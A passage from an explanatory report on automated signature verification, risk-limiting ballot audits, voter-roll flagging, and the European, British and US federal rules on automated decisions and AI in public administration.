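Nevada's current rules on signature software date from 2021, the year after these cases. Before each election, a county must test that its device applies the same standards as a person would. If that rule is taken literally, Clark County's machine could hardly pass, because it sends most signatures to people, who then accept many of them. Colorado words its test more sensibly, requiring that the device not accept a signature that a reasonably trained election judge would reject.

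Both states also require a team with members from different parties to recheck a random sample of the software's acceptances every day, 1% in Nevada and at least 5% in Colorado. If the team rejects even one signature in the sample, the county must stop using the device until it has worked with the state to fix the problem. Nevada's rule is in a regulation published by the Nevada Legislature.

The size of the sample makes a large difference. Suppose the software accepts 20,000 signatures a day, and a team would reject one in 1,000 of them, or 20. The chance that a sample of *n* signatures contains at least one is

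1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance is about 18% for Nevada's 200 signatures and 63% for Colorado's 1,000. A county that takes the smaller sample for ten days has an 86% chance of finding the problem, but by then it will have accepted about 200 such signatures. Nevada counties may start counting 15 days before election day, so many of those ballots may already be out of their envelopes.

The audit's reviewers also make mistakes. If the team wrongly rejects a genuine signature, the county has to switch off a machine that was working, perhaps in its busiest week. This gives counties a reason to set the threshold high, which sends more genuine signatures to staff. That may help explain why Clark County's machine was accepting only 20% to 25% of envelopes by October 2024, although a change in the stored signatures or in the software could have had the same effect.

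Poor records can weaken the check further. When Clark County's auditors examined its postal voting program in July 2023, they found that the daily reports listed the sampled signatures but didn't separately record the total, according to the county's *Elections Mail In Ballot Follow Up Audit Report*. Without that total, it is harder for others to confirm that a sample reached 1%.

### Mistakes by the people who review

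Since only people can reject a signature, every valid ballot rejected for a supposed mismatch is partly a human mistake. *Complaint (2024)*, filed in a lawsuit against California's law, alleges that counties rejected the ballots of tens of thousands of lawful voters in recent elections, even though those voters had signed themselves. If that is right, a presumption in the voter's favor and a demanding standard of proof did not prevent these rejections. The UCLA Voting Rights Project told the state senate's elections committee that it was unclear whether officials follow the presumption.

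It also cited studies showing that counties disproportionately reject the ballots of Black, Latino and Asian American voters. California forbids reviewers to consider race and tells them to hide identifying information at first, but a signature is a written name, which can suggest the voter's background. Naming customs may also contribute to the disparity. A voter with two last names may sign with only one, and California and Nevada now tell reviewers not to treat that alone as a mismatch.

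Nevada counties must audit employees who check signatures and retrain or remove anyone with an irregular acceptance or rejection rate. This can identify a clerk who is much stricter than the others, but not an office where everyone is too strict. Colorado used a similar test until December 2025, when the Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025) replaced it. Counties there must now recheck a random 2% of each judge's or team's decisions or 50 decisions, whichever is fewer, and nobody may audit their own work.

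If a judge makes a mistake in one decision out of 100, a sample of 50 decisions has only about a 40% chance of including a mistake. Checking the sample is more likely to catch a judge who misunderstands the rules than one who is occasionally careless.

Colorado is also trying to give reviewers better evidence. By September 15 each year, counties must request a new signature from voters aged 17 to 25 and from anyone with fewer than two signatures on file, unless the voter had a signature accepted in the previous three months. Young voters have had less time to accumulate signatures on file, so reviewers have fewer to compare when their handwriting varies. Counties must also add signatures from accepted envelopes to voters' files within 45 days of an election, instead of 120.

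### How voters rescue their ballots

When reviewers agree on a mismatch, the voter gets a last chance to fix the problem, through a process called notice and cure. California officials normally have to mail a notice by the next business day, with a prepaid return envelope, and also call, text or email if they have the voter's contact details. Nevada counties must contact the voter by mail, by telephone if they have a number, and electronically if they have an address. Colorado officials must send a letter, and an email where possible, within three days of confirming the mismatch and no later than two days after the election.

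What the voter has to send back matters as much as the deadline. A Nevada voter can answer questions about personal details from the registration form, and a Colorado voter returns a form with a copy of an identity document, so neither has to produce a signature that is a closer match. California gives voters much longer but asks for a signed statement, and officials compare that signature with the voter's file under the same standard as before. A voter whose handwriting has changed after a stroke could do everything the letter asks and still fail. Colorado's method avoids this problem but is harder for people without an identity document or a way to copy it.

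The replies are also some of the best evidence of how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose a county sends 1,000 letters, 600 voters confirm that they signed, five say they didn't, and 395 never answer. At least 60% of the reviewers' doubts were mistaken. If the voters who didn't answer resemble those who did, the figure is over 99%. But as with Wisconsin's postcards, it is hard to know why people didn't answer.

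Under Colorado law, if the voter doesn't return the form within eight days of the election, the clerk must leave the ballot uncounted and send copies of both signatures to the district attorney for investigation. Someone who was traveling that week could lose their vote and be referred to a prosecutor, with handwriting as the only evidence.

### More counties, and a possible shortcut

Since the Clark County cases, Washoe County, Nevada, which includes Reno, has also begun using signature software. Its *Automatic Signature Verification* describes the same steps as state law: a threshold, manual review, a daily 1% audit and a chance to cure. Neither Washoe nor San Bernardino calls its software AI in these explanations.

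California's *Senate Bill No. 3* (2025) changed the state's signature law in October 2025. The amended section requires officials who use software to follow the state's regulations, but the regulations on signature software require only that people compare the signatures it rejects. They don't require a test or an audit of the ones it accepts. The UCLA Voting Rights Project has proposed that every county audit its signature checks in each election cycle, as in Washington state.

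A recent bill in the Colorado General Assembly would, as introduced, let counties use a pair of judges from different parties for the first signature comparison, instead of one judge. If the pair found a mismatch, only one more judge would have to agree, so rejecting a signature would still take three people. But the bill applies the same step when a device can't find a match. Read literally, it would then require only one judge to agree that the signature didn't match, and the ballot would go uncounted unless the voter answered the letter.

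## Checking machine counts by hand: audits of paper ballots

After election workers separate a ballot from its envelope, a scanner's reading determines whether the vote on it counts. This reading is automated but doesn't flag any voter, so if the scanner misses a mark, neither the voter nor the election office learns of it. People could find such mistakes by recounting every ballot, but in many places they read a random sample instead. Both methods require a record of the votes that doesn't depend on the machine, which some German voters did not have in 2005.

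### The German judgment on voting computers

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. They pressed keys on a panel, and the machine stored their votes only in electronic memory. At the end of the day, it added up the votes and could print the totals. Two people challenged the use of these machines, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that it had been unconstitutional.

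The court held that elections must be public, so when a state uses voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the voting and the count "reliably and without special expert knowledge." With the Nedap machines, poll workers could see that somebody had voted and compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but they couldn't see whether the machine had stored the right choice. In a recount, the machine would read the same memory again and repeat any mistake in it.

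A federal technical institute had tested sample machines, and officials sealed and guarded the ones in use. The court decided that these precautions could not replace a check by citizens. Experts test a machine long before the election, and everyone else has to trust their findings. Publishing the software would help little, because only specialists could judge it. The interior ministry had refused to release even the test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets. The court added that fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas a single faulty program can affect every machine that runs it.

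This standard requires more than meaningful review. Even if an official had privately examined a Nedap machine and been able to reject its total, voters would have had to trust the official instead of the machine.

The judgment did not ban voting machines. Supporters of the machines argued that they prevent counting errors and keep voters from accidentally casting invalid votes. The court replied that a machine can do this and still leave a separate record. The court mentioned machines that print a slip for the voter to check and scanners that read marked ballots. It let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested that the machines had miscounted.

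### How a risk-limiting audit works

Many audits check a fixed share of the votes. California, for example, requires counties to hand count the ballots from 1% of precincts. But a fixed share may be far more than is needed to confirm a landslide and too little to confirm a close result. A risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, instead continues until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough.

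The audit depends on secure paper ballots, so officials first need good evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered any. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues call an audit of unreliable paper "security theater" in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019). Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020), a guide from an American nonprofit that works on voting technology, also requires a manifest listing every container of ballots and how many ballots it holds.

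Next, the auditors draw a random sample of ballots in public. Lindeman and Stark (2012) recommend rolling dice to produce a starting number, or seed, which a published program turns into a list of ballots. The list can't be predicted before the roll, and anyone can check it afterward by running the program with the same seed. If three boxes hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots and the program picks number 254, the auditors take the 24th ballot from the second box.

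People then read the votes on each sampled ballot. After each ballot or batch, they apply a stopping rule, a formula for deciding whether the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough to end the audit. If it doesn't, they draw more ballots. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result.

When auditors can't find a ballot, they count it as a vote for the loser, which weakens support for the machine's result. In Denton County, Texas, by contrast, a missing reply counted against the voter.

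The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop without a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. With a 5% limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. If one reported outcome in 1,000 were wrong, at most one in 20,000 would be wrong and still pass the audit, so a 5% limit doesn't mean that 5% of audited results are wrong. The limit holds whether the error comes from a software bug, a careless setup or fraud, as long as the paper ballots are sound. It applies only to who won, so the exact vote totals may still be wrong after the audit confirms the winner.

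### Why one method needs 310 ballots and another 15,000

Suppose 100,000 people vote and the machines report 51,000 votes for Alice and 49,000 for Bob, a margin of 2%. The risk limit is 5%.

Some scanners keep a record of how they read each ballot. Auditors can then do a comparison audit, checking each sampled ballot against its own record. If they find no discrepancies, the number of ballots they need is

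*n* = 2γ × ln(1/α) / *m*

where α is the risk limit, *m* is the margin in votes divided by all ballots cast, and γ is a constant slightly above 1 that the auditors fix in advance. Lindeman and Stark suggest 1.03905. This gives

2 × 1.03905 × ln(20) / 0.02 ≈ 311.3

so the audit can stop after 312 matching ballots. The same formula gives about 239 at a 10% risk limit, and Lindeman and Stark's own table, which uses rounded constants, has 240.

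This small sample is enough because the outcome could be wrong only if many records were wrong. For Bob to have at least tied, the machines must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total. The chance that 312 random ballots include none of them is 0.99^312, or about 4.3%. With γ at exactly 1, the formula would require only 300 ballots, but a single vote for Bob recorded as a vote for Alice would then force a full hand count. The 12 extra ballots make it possible to avoid a full hand count after such an error.

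Discrepancies make the audit longer. If *a* ballots in the sample overstate Alice's lead by one vote and *b* overstate it by two, Mohanty and colleagues give a rule that, leaving out errors in Bob's favor, comes to

*n* ≥ (2γ / *m*) × [ln(1/α) + *a* × ln(2γ / (2γ − 1)) + *b* × ln(γ / (γ − 1))]

In this example, each one-vote error adds about 68 ballots and each two-vote error about 341. Errors that cost Alice votes shorten the audit.

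Without a record of each ballot, auditors can do a ballot-polling audit, in which they examine a random sample of the paper ballots. *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, describes a common method. If the reported result is 51% for Alice and 49% for Bob, the auditors start with the number 1 and multiply it by 1.02 for each sampled vote for Alice and by 0.98 for each one for Bob. These multipliers are twice the reported shares. The auditors stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5%.

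If the reported result is right, 100 ballots will contain about 51 votes for Alice and 49 for Bob, and

1.02^51 × 0.98^49 ≈ 1.02

So 100 ballots raise the number by only about 2%, and it takes about 150 such groups, or 15,000 ballots, to get from 1 to 20. The approximate formula in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) is

average *n* ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) / *m*²

which gives 14,979. A fuller version in *RAIRE* (2019) gives about 15,030. These are averages, and an unlucky sample can take much longer.

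| Margin | Comparison audit, no discrepancies | Ballot-polling audit, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 600 |
| 5% | 125 | 2,400 |
| 2% | 312 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 623 | 60,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,246 | 240,000 |

Halving the margin doubles the work of a comparison audit and quadruples the work of a ballot-polling audit. In a race with 100,000 ballots and a margin of 0.5%, counting every ballot by hand would be easier than doing a ballot-polling audit.

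The number of ballots an audit must check hardly depends on how many were cast. Lindeman and Stark calculated that checking about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California at a 10% risk limit, although Californians cast 13.7 million. The audit method makes a large difference. Georgia's 2022 audit counted whole batches of ballots, more than 231,000 cards in all, and Stark (2023) estimated that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

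The German court did not consider audits of this kind. Citizens can watch people read the sampled ballots and can do the arithmetic themselves by hand, but most would have to trust the formula. A full hand count requires less trust in mathematics, but Mohanty and colleagues argue that it is harder for the public to follow because there is much more to watch.

### How people settle ambiguous marks

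A voter who presses lightly may leave a mark that the scanner reads as no vote. If a voter rests the pen beside a second name, the scanner may read votes for two candidates and count neither. Lindeman and Stark expect a few such errors in any audit of hand-marked ballots. But they say a working system should hardly ever give one candidate's vote to another, which changes the margin between them by two votes. That is why these two-vote errors lengthen the audit so much.

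People can use the rest of the ballot to interpret an unclear mark. If the same faint stroke appears beside one name in every contest, it is probably how that voter marks a choice. If one oval is full and another contains a dot, the dot is probably a slip of the pen.

Officials must set the rules for reading such marks before the audit starts, so that auditors can't settle a doubtful mark in whichever way lets them stop sooner. In Colorado, according to Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026), a Democrat and a Republican from the county examine each sampled ballot. They enter their reading into software, which compares it with the machine's. Recording their own reading gives them less opportunity to just agree with the scanner.

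Different readings of the same ballots can change the totals slightly. For a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, doctoral student Kai Wang wrote software to read images of all 7,120 ballots and checked difficult ones by hand. Wang counted slightly more votes than the official count did. The same candidate won the race for mayor, but by 192 votes instead of 194. Auditors then read 198 randomly chosen ballots and agreed with Wang's reading of every one.

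When auditors find a faint vote that the scanner missed, they enter the error into the audit's formula, but the vote stays uncounted unless the audit leads to a full hand count.

### Colorado since 2017

Colorado passed its audit law in 2009 and first carried it out in 2017, according to Mueller's *Colorado completes November 7 election audit*. Counties must finish the audit before the results become final. Verified Voting explains that the audit continues until it meets the risk limit for the state's target contests or a full hand count is done.

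The state draws the seed in public. For the 2025 election, 20 dice rolls produced a 20-digit number, which the state published along with the code of its audit software (Colorado Secretary of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). For the June 2026 primary, officials drew the seed on July 13, three days after the counties had finished counting, and the audit ended on July 15.

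Colorado has audited every statewide election since 2017. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026) reports that no audit has ever traced a discrepancy to equipment "not working as intended." This is a good record, but people and machines may still have disagreed about some ballots, because a scanner that ignores a very light mark may be working as intended.

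The audit of the November 2026 midterms also confirmed the results, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). Brown (2026) reported in *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* that voters cast nearly 2.74 million ballots, almost 95% of them by mail.

Republicans in six counties still refused to certify the results. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the refusals had no effect, because a county board needs only a majority to certify, and the state certified the election on November 27. In Boulder County, the party objected that the audit covered only races "won by wide margins" and that the board could not verify signature checks or the chain of custody, the record of who has held the ballots. The county clerk called the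 refusal a political stunt, and a Boulder Republican who defended it said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing.

The objection is partly right. The risk limit applies only to the target contests, so a close local race outside them doesn't get the same guarantee. An audit also takes the ballots in the box as given, so it can't detect a valid ballot that never reached the scanner because a clerk rejected the signature, or an envelope that the software accepted although someone other than the voter signed it. Lindeman and Stark themselves want a separate check of the chain of custody. These limits are reasons for more checks, but not for doubting the count that the audit confirmed.

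Colorado also recounted ballots by machine after a Republican primary for secretary of state. Counties tested their equipment and scanned all the ballots again, and only a handful of votes changed, according to Common Cause's *Colorado Primary Election Results Reaffirmed in Recount*. A second scan can reveal a skipped batch, but a scanner that misreads a certain kind of mark will probably misread it again. People reading even a small sample of the ballots could notice that error.

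### What carries over to voter flags

An election office can estimate how often its flags are wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose Texas had drawn 200 of its 2,724 citizenship flags at random and spent an hour on each, looking at license records, passports and registration forms, and visiting voters who didn't answer. This would have taken one person about five weeks. If 44 of the 200 were citizens, the estimated share of false flags would be 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 28%. In Denton County, letters alone could not show whether 14% or 83% of the flags were false.

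The sample is useful only if someone resolves nearly every case in it. If 100 of the 200 voters can't be found, the office again has to guess why they didn't respond.

As with ballots, the size of the whole list hardly matters. In West Bengal, a random sample of 1,000 of the 2.7 million people whom judges removed would have shown the share of wrong removals to within about three percentage points, if the tribunals had decided each case correctly. At their early pace of about 552 cases a day, that was two days' work. The appeals they decided instead were not a random sample. (Measuring how good the reviewers are is a separate task, which requires test cases with known answers.)

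Offices could also use the audits' stopping rule. If a sample contained too many false flags, the office would have to examine every flag before acting on any, just as auditors count every ballot by hand when a sample leaves the result in doubt.

But an acceptable error rate means something different for a count than for a list of voters. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that a hand count of more than a million ballots in the state's November 2026 audit matched the machine count on 99.98% of possible votes. In the race between Alice and Bob, the same rate would mean 20 errors in 100,000 ballots. Even if all 20 were votes for Bob that the scanner counted for Alice, Alice would still have won by 1,960 votes. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

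Leaving ineligible voters on the roll doesn't make up for removing eligible ones. If an office makes 20 errors of each kind, the roll has the right number of names, but 20 people have lost their right to vote. In the Texas example, reviewing the sample would clear the 44 citizens found in it and suggest that about 555 more were among the other 2,524 flagged voters, without showing who they were. Somebody would still have to examine each of those 2,524 cases before cancelling a registration.

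Auditors can check a machine count afterward because the paper ballots still exist. If poll workers turn away a voter whom the election office removed from the rolls by mistake, there is no ballot to count later. A provisional ballot avoids this problem because the vote is already on paper. In West Bengal, people whose appeals were still pending in April could not vote, so they have no ballots to add to the count even if they win.

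## What the law requires in Europe, Britain and US federal agencies

Flagged voters in Texas, Wisconsin and West Bengal depended mostly on election rules, such as the American ban on systematic removals in the last 90 days before a federal election, and on how careful individual officials were. Europe and Britain also have general laws on decisions made by computer, and the US government has rules for its own use of AI. To see what these laws and rules would do for a voter, suppose a central agency compares a voter roll with other records and its software flags somebody as ineligible. The local election office receives the flag, an official confirms it, and the voter's name comes off the roll.

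The outcome under most of these rules depends on what the official did before confirming the flag. Under the laws that apply only to AI, it also depends on whether the software uses machine learning or just fixed rules.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

In 1978, France barred its courts from basing a judgment of someone's behavior on automated processing alone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces how the EU turned this idea into a wider rule in 1995 and then into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Election offices must follow the GDPR too. In a 2022 case about filming the count at Bulgarian polling places, the Court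 of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that organizing an election is not exempt from the GDPR.

Losing a registration is clearly a legal effect. The 2017 joint guidelines on Article 22 from the EU's data protection authorities list the right to vote in an election as an example of a legal right that a decision can affect. A letter asking a voter for documents probably has no legal effect by itself. But if the office's computer sends the letter and deletes the registration if the voter has not replied within 30 days, the deletion has a legal effect, and the voter's failure to reply does not count as human involvement in the decision.

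Under the guidelines, an office can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, so the removal in the example may still be solely automated even though an official took part. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, which is nearly the same as meaningful review. The guidelines don't mention time, but nobody can consider all the relevant data in a few seconds, so an officer in West Bengal who signed thousands of notices a day "after application of mind" would probably have failed this test. The guidelines also tell organizations to record how much a person is involved and at what stage, which would give a court or regulator something to check.

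Temporary measures can also count as decisions. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million, partly because its software had suspended the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, explains that these suspensions were automated decisions because no person was involved. According to a report carried by Euronext, Uber replied that the suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently close such accounts without human review.

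By the same reasoning, if software suspends a flagged voter until an official reviews the case, the suspension is already an automated decision. Missouri's clerks suspended voters by hand, but they did so on the state's instructions and before anyone had verified the flags, so their role would hardly count as human involvement under the guidelines. Even a brief suspension prevents a voter from voting if an election falls within it, whereas a driver suspended for the same period loses some income.

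### When the flag is itself the decision

The central agency and the election office in the example could each tell the voter that the other was responsible, because the agency only supplied information and the office only acted on it. A German woman, whom the court calls OQ, had this problem when a lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners made the decisions.

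In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision, as long as the lender "draws strongly" on it.

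The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know. A voter could face the same problem if a local office receives only the words "not a citizen" from a central database.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the least clear question in the case was whether a score is a decision, and that the court answered it using the German court's description of how lenders behave. So the same score might not be a decision if lenders treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

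If local officials remove nearly everyone the central agency flags, the flag itself probably counts as the decision. The agency would then need a legal basis for it and would have to explain its method to the voter, even though a local official carried out the removal. This is an inference from a case about credit, and the court did not set a percentage above which a third party "draws strongly" on a score.

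A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that officials are just following the software, because careful officials would also confirm nearly every flag if nearly every flag were right. Reviewers have to compare the rate with the software's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose the software flags 1,000 voters and 220 of them are eligible, the same share of false flags that the Bipartisan Policy Center found for SAVE. An official who catches every mistake will confirm 780 flags. One who confirms 990 has cleared at most 10 of the 220 eligible voters and is plainly following the software. An office that has never measured the software's precision can't tell these two officials apart by their confirmation rates.

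If the election office runs the software itself, the voter doesn't need the SCHUFA judgment, because no second organization is involved. The only question is whether the official's review was more than a formality.

### What a law has to include before a machine may decide

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organization may leave a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes it. A voter has no contract with the election office, and few people would consent to their own removal, so the election office would have to rely on a law. Many European countries probably need one because their electoral rolls are linked to the population register. When a registry records a death, software may remove the person's name from the roll without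 anyone at the election office checking.

A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain safeguards. Article 22 specifies minimum safeguards only for decisions based on a contract or consent, where people must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a person at the organization intervene. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court held that a law authorizing such decisions must provide at least the same safeguards. It must also require suitable statistical methods and measures to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. And it can't set aside the GDPR's general principles, including that personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An office that removed citizens because of old immigration records would have trouble complying with that principle even if a person had reviewed every case.

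These safeguards still allow an office to remove a voter first and have a person review the case later, and only if the voter asks. Under the GDPR, an organization normally has a month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex. If a voter discovers the removal three weeks before an election, the office could meet its deadline and decide in the voter's favor, but only after the polls have closed.

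The rule is stricter for sensitive data, which include fingerprints and faces when software uses them to identify people. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Signature software may fall under this rule too, because the GDPR's definition of biometric data covers behavior as well as physical features. If it does, a European country would need an especially well-justified law to let software reject postal ballots by itself, which the American state laws on signature checks don't allow.

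People are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Rijo describes a February 2025 judgment in which the same court held that an organization must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organization that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to a court or the responsible authority rather than simply refuse to answer. For a voter whose father's name didn't match an old roll, a useful explanation would presumably identify the two records and the spelling that differed, so that the voter would at least know which document to bring.

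### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new version described automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, and it specified that a company could automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would probably have mattered less for voters, because an election office would still have needed a law authorizing the removal of a voter.

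The EU's national governments, negotiating in the Council, moved away from this plan. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that their first compromise draft left out the change to Article 22. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes the article as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, the European Parliament still had no position, and final negotiations can't begin until it has one, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. So Article 22 has not changed, and the SCHUFA judgment still applies to it.

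### Whether the EU AI Act covers voter rolls

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, but an election tool must first meet the Act's definition of AI. An AI system infers from its input how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The Act would therefore not cover Crosscheck's exact matching of names and birth dates, however many voters it flagged, but would cover software that has learned to compare faces or signatures.

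The Act's Annex III lists most high-risk uses. Point 8(b) covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or the way people vote. The Act goes by the purpose that the system's provider gives in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The purpose of an eligibility tool is to correct the roll, so point 8(b) seems not to cover it, even though a tool that wrongly removes thousands of voters can change an outcome. Point 8(b) also leaves out systems whose output people don't encounter directly, such as software for organizing a campaign, which suggests that it is meant to cover persuasion.

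Point 8(b) most likely does not cover eligibility tools. The preamble gives some support for a broader reading because it explains the point partly as a protection of the right to vote, but the danger it describes is undue external interference, and an election office checking its own list does not fit that description well. The point would cover a tool designed to strip an opponent's supporters from the roll, though a company is unlikely to state that purpose in the tool's manual.

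Other entries in Annex III apply to similar decisions. One covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance and services, but a vote is not a form of assistance. Another covers migration, including asylum claims, visas and residence permits, but checking whether a registered voter is a citizen serves a different purpose.

The entry on biometrics fits some election software better. It covers systems that identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. A search through stored voter photographs for people registered twice, like the one announced in West Bengal, could qualify. A polling-place camera that only confirms that a voter matches their identity card would not, because the Act exempts such checks.

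If an election tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires the office using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

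For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Applied to suspected duplicate voters, this rule would be a much better safeguard than a local official marking names on a phone. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each case, so an office could formally comply by having two people each spend a few seconds on it.

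A system on the list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. If a court read point 8(b) broadly, the maker of a flagging tool would probably rely on this exemption and argue that the official makes the decision. But the exemption does not apply if the system materially influences the outcome, as a flag does when officials nearly always follow it.

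It is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, which under the GDPR includes using personal data to evaluate their "location or movements." Software may well be profiling voters if it infers from scattered records that they have probably moved, but probably isn't if it looks for their names in a list of deaths.

The Act also creates a right to an explanation. If an office uses a high-risk system from the list to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, a person who believes the decision harmed their fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even if an official genuinely made the decision. The office must also tell people that it is using such a system on them.

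None of these duties applies yet. Digital Policy Alert records that the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on May 7, 2026, to set fixed dates, including one for the duty to tell people, and the resulting amendment took effect in July. The duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, which would cover any election software that counts as high-risk, now begin on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, begin on August 2, 2028.

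### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that Britain now permits significant automated decisions as long as there are safeguards, with tighter limits on those that involve sensitive data.

The new text is clearer than the old one about what makes a decision "solely" automated. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, published by the UK's data protection regulator, explained that "solely" in the earlier rule meant that the process was totally automated. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the EU guidelines' main point is now part of the statute. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must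 consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

The government can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. It could use this power to require that reviewers see certain evidence, or to let a quick glance at a screen qualify.

If the official in the example merely confirmed the flag, the office would have to tell the voter about the decision and let them respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. Unlike EU law, these articles would not normally require a specific law authorizing the automated removal. As in the EU, the person may intervene only after the voter's name has been removed.

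Election law fills part of this gap by requiring an official to decide. In Great Britain, a voter's entry stays on the register until the registration officer determines that the voter was not entitled to it or no longer is. Data protection law provides a way to ask whether the officer actually made that decision.

### The Council of Europe's texts

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In December 2024, its advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, adopted a declaration on how the commission's 2002 code of good practice in elections applies to digital technologies and AI. Neither text is binding, but the code covers mistakes in the voter roll whatever their cause, so it applies whether or not the software involved counts as AI.

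To address the timing problem, the code also calls for a procedure, subject to control by the courts, for registering voters missing from the roll. It recommends allowing three to five days to file an election appeal and another three to five for a first decision. By comparison, West Bengal's tribunals, which the code doesn't cover, still had millions of appeals waiting seven months after the election.

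The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024 and binds only states that ratify it. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, these states must provide effective procedural safeguards. They must also ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed."

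That wording fits the example better than "solely" does. If an official took a flag seriously, checked it briefly and then followed it, the flag substantially informed the decision, so the voter would not have to prove that the official approved it without considering it. The treaty's official commentary mentions human review, before or after the decision, as one possible safeguard. But the treaty lets each state choose its own measures, and like the AI Act, it doesn't apply to software that only follows fixed rules.

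### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies may use AI. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI and assess its effects before using it, then monitor it, train the people who operate it and ensure human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people harmed by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and a senior official at each can waive requirements in particular cases.

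The central agency in the example could be USCIS, which runs SAVE. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules people have written, and SAVE's search of government databases appears to be such a system. Even if SAVE qualified, the memorandum would bind USCIS but not the state or county office that cancels the registration. A county that bought machine-learning software to search its own roll would also have no duties under the memorandum. The memorandum is an instruction from one part of the government to others, so it gives voters little they could enforce in court.

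USCIS describes SAVE as a tool and leaves the decision to the states, an arrangement similar to the one in the SCHUFA case. In Europe, a court could treat such a flag as the decision and hold the agency that issued it responsible. The American memorandum has no clear equivalent, although "principal basis" might be broad enough to cover a flag on which another government acts.

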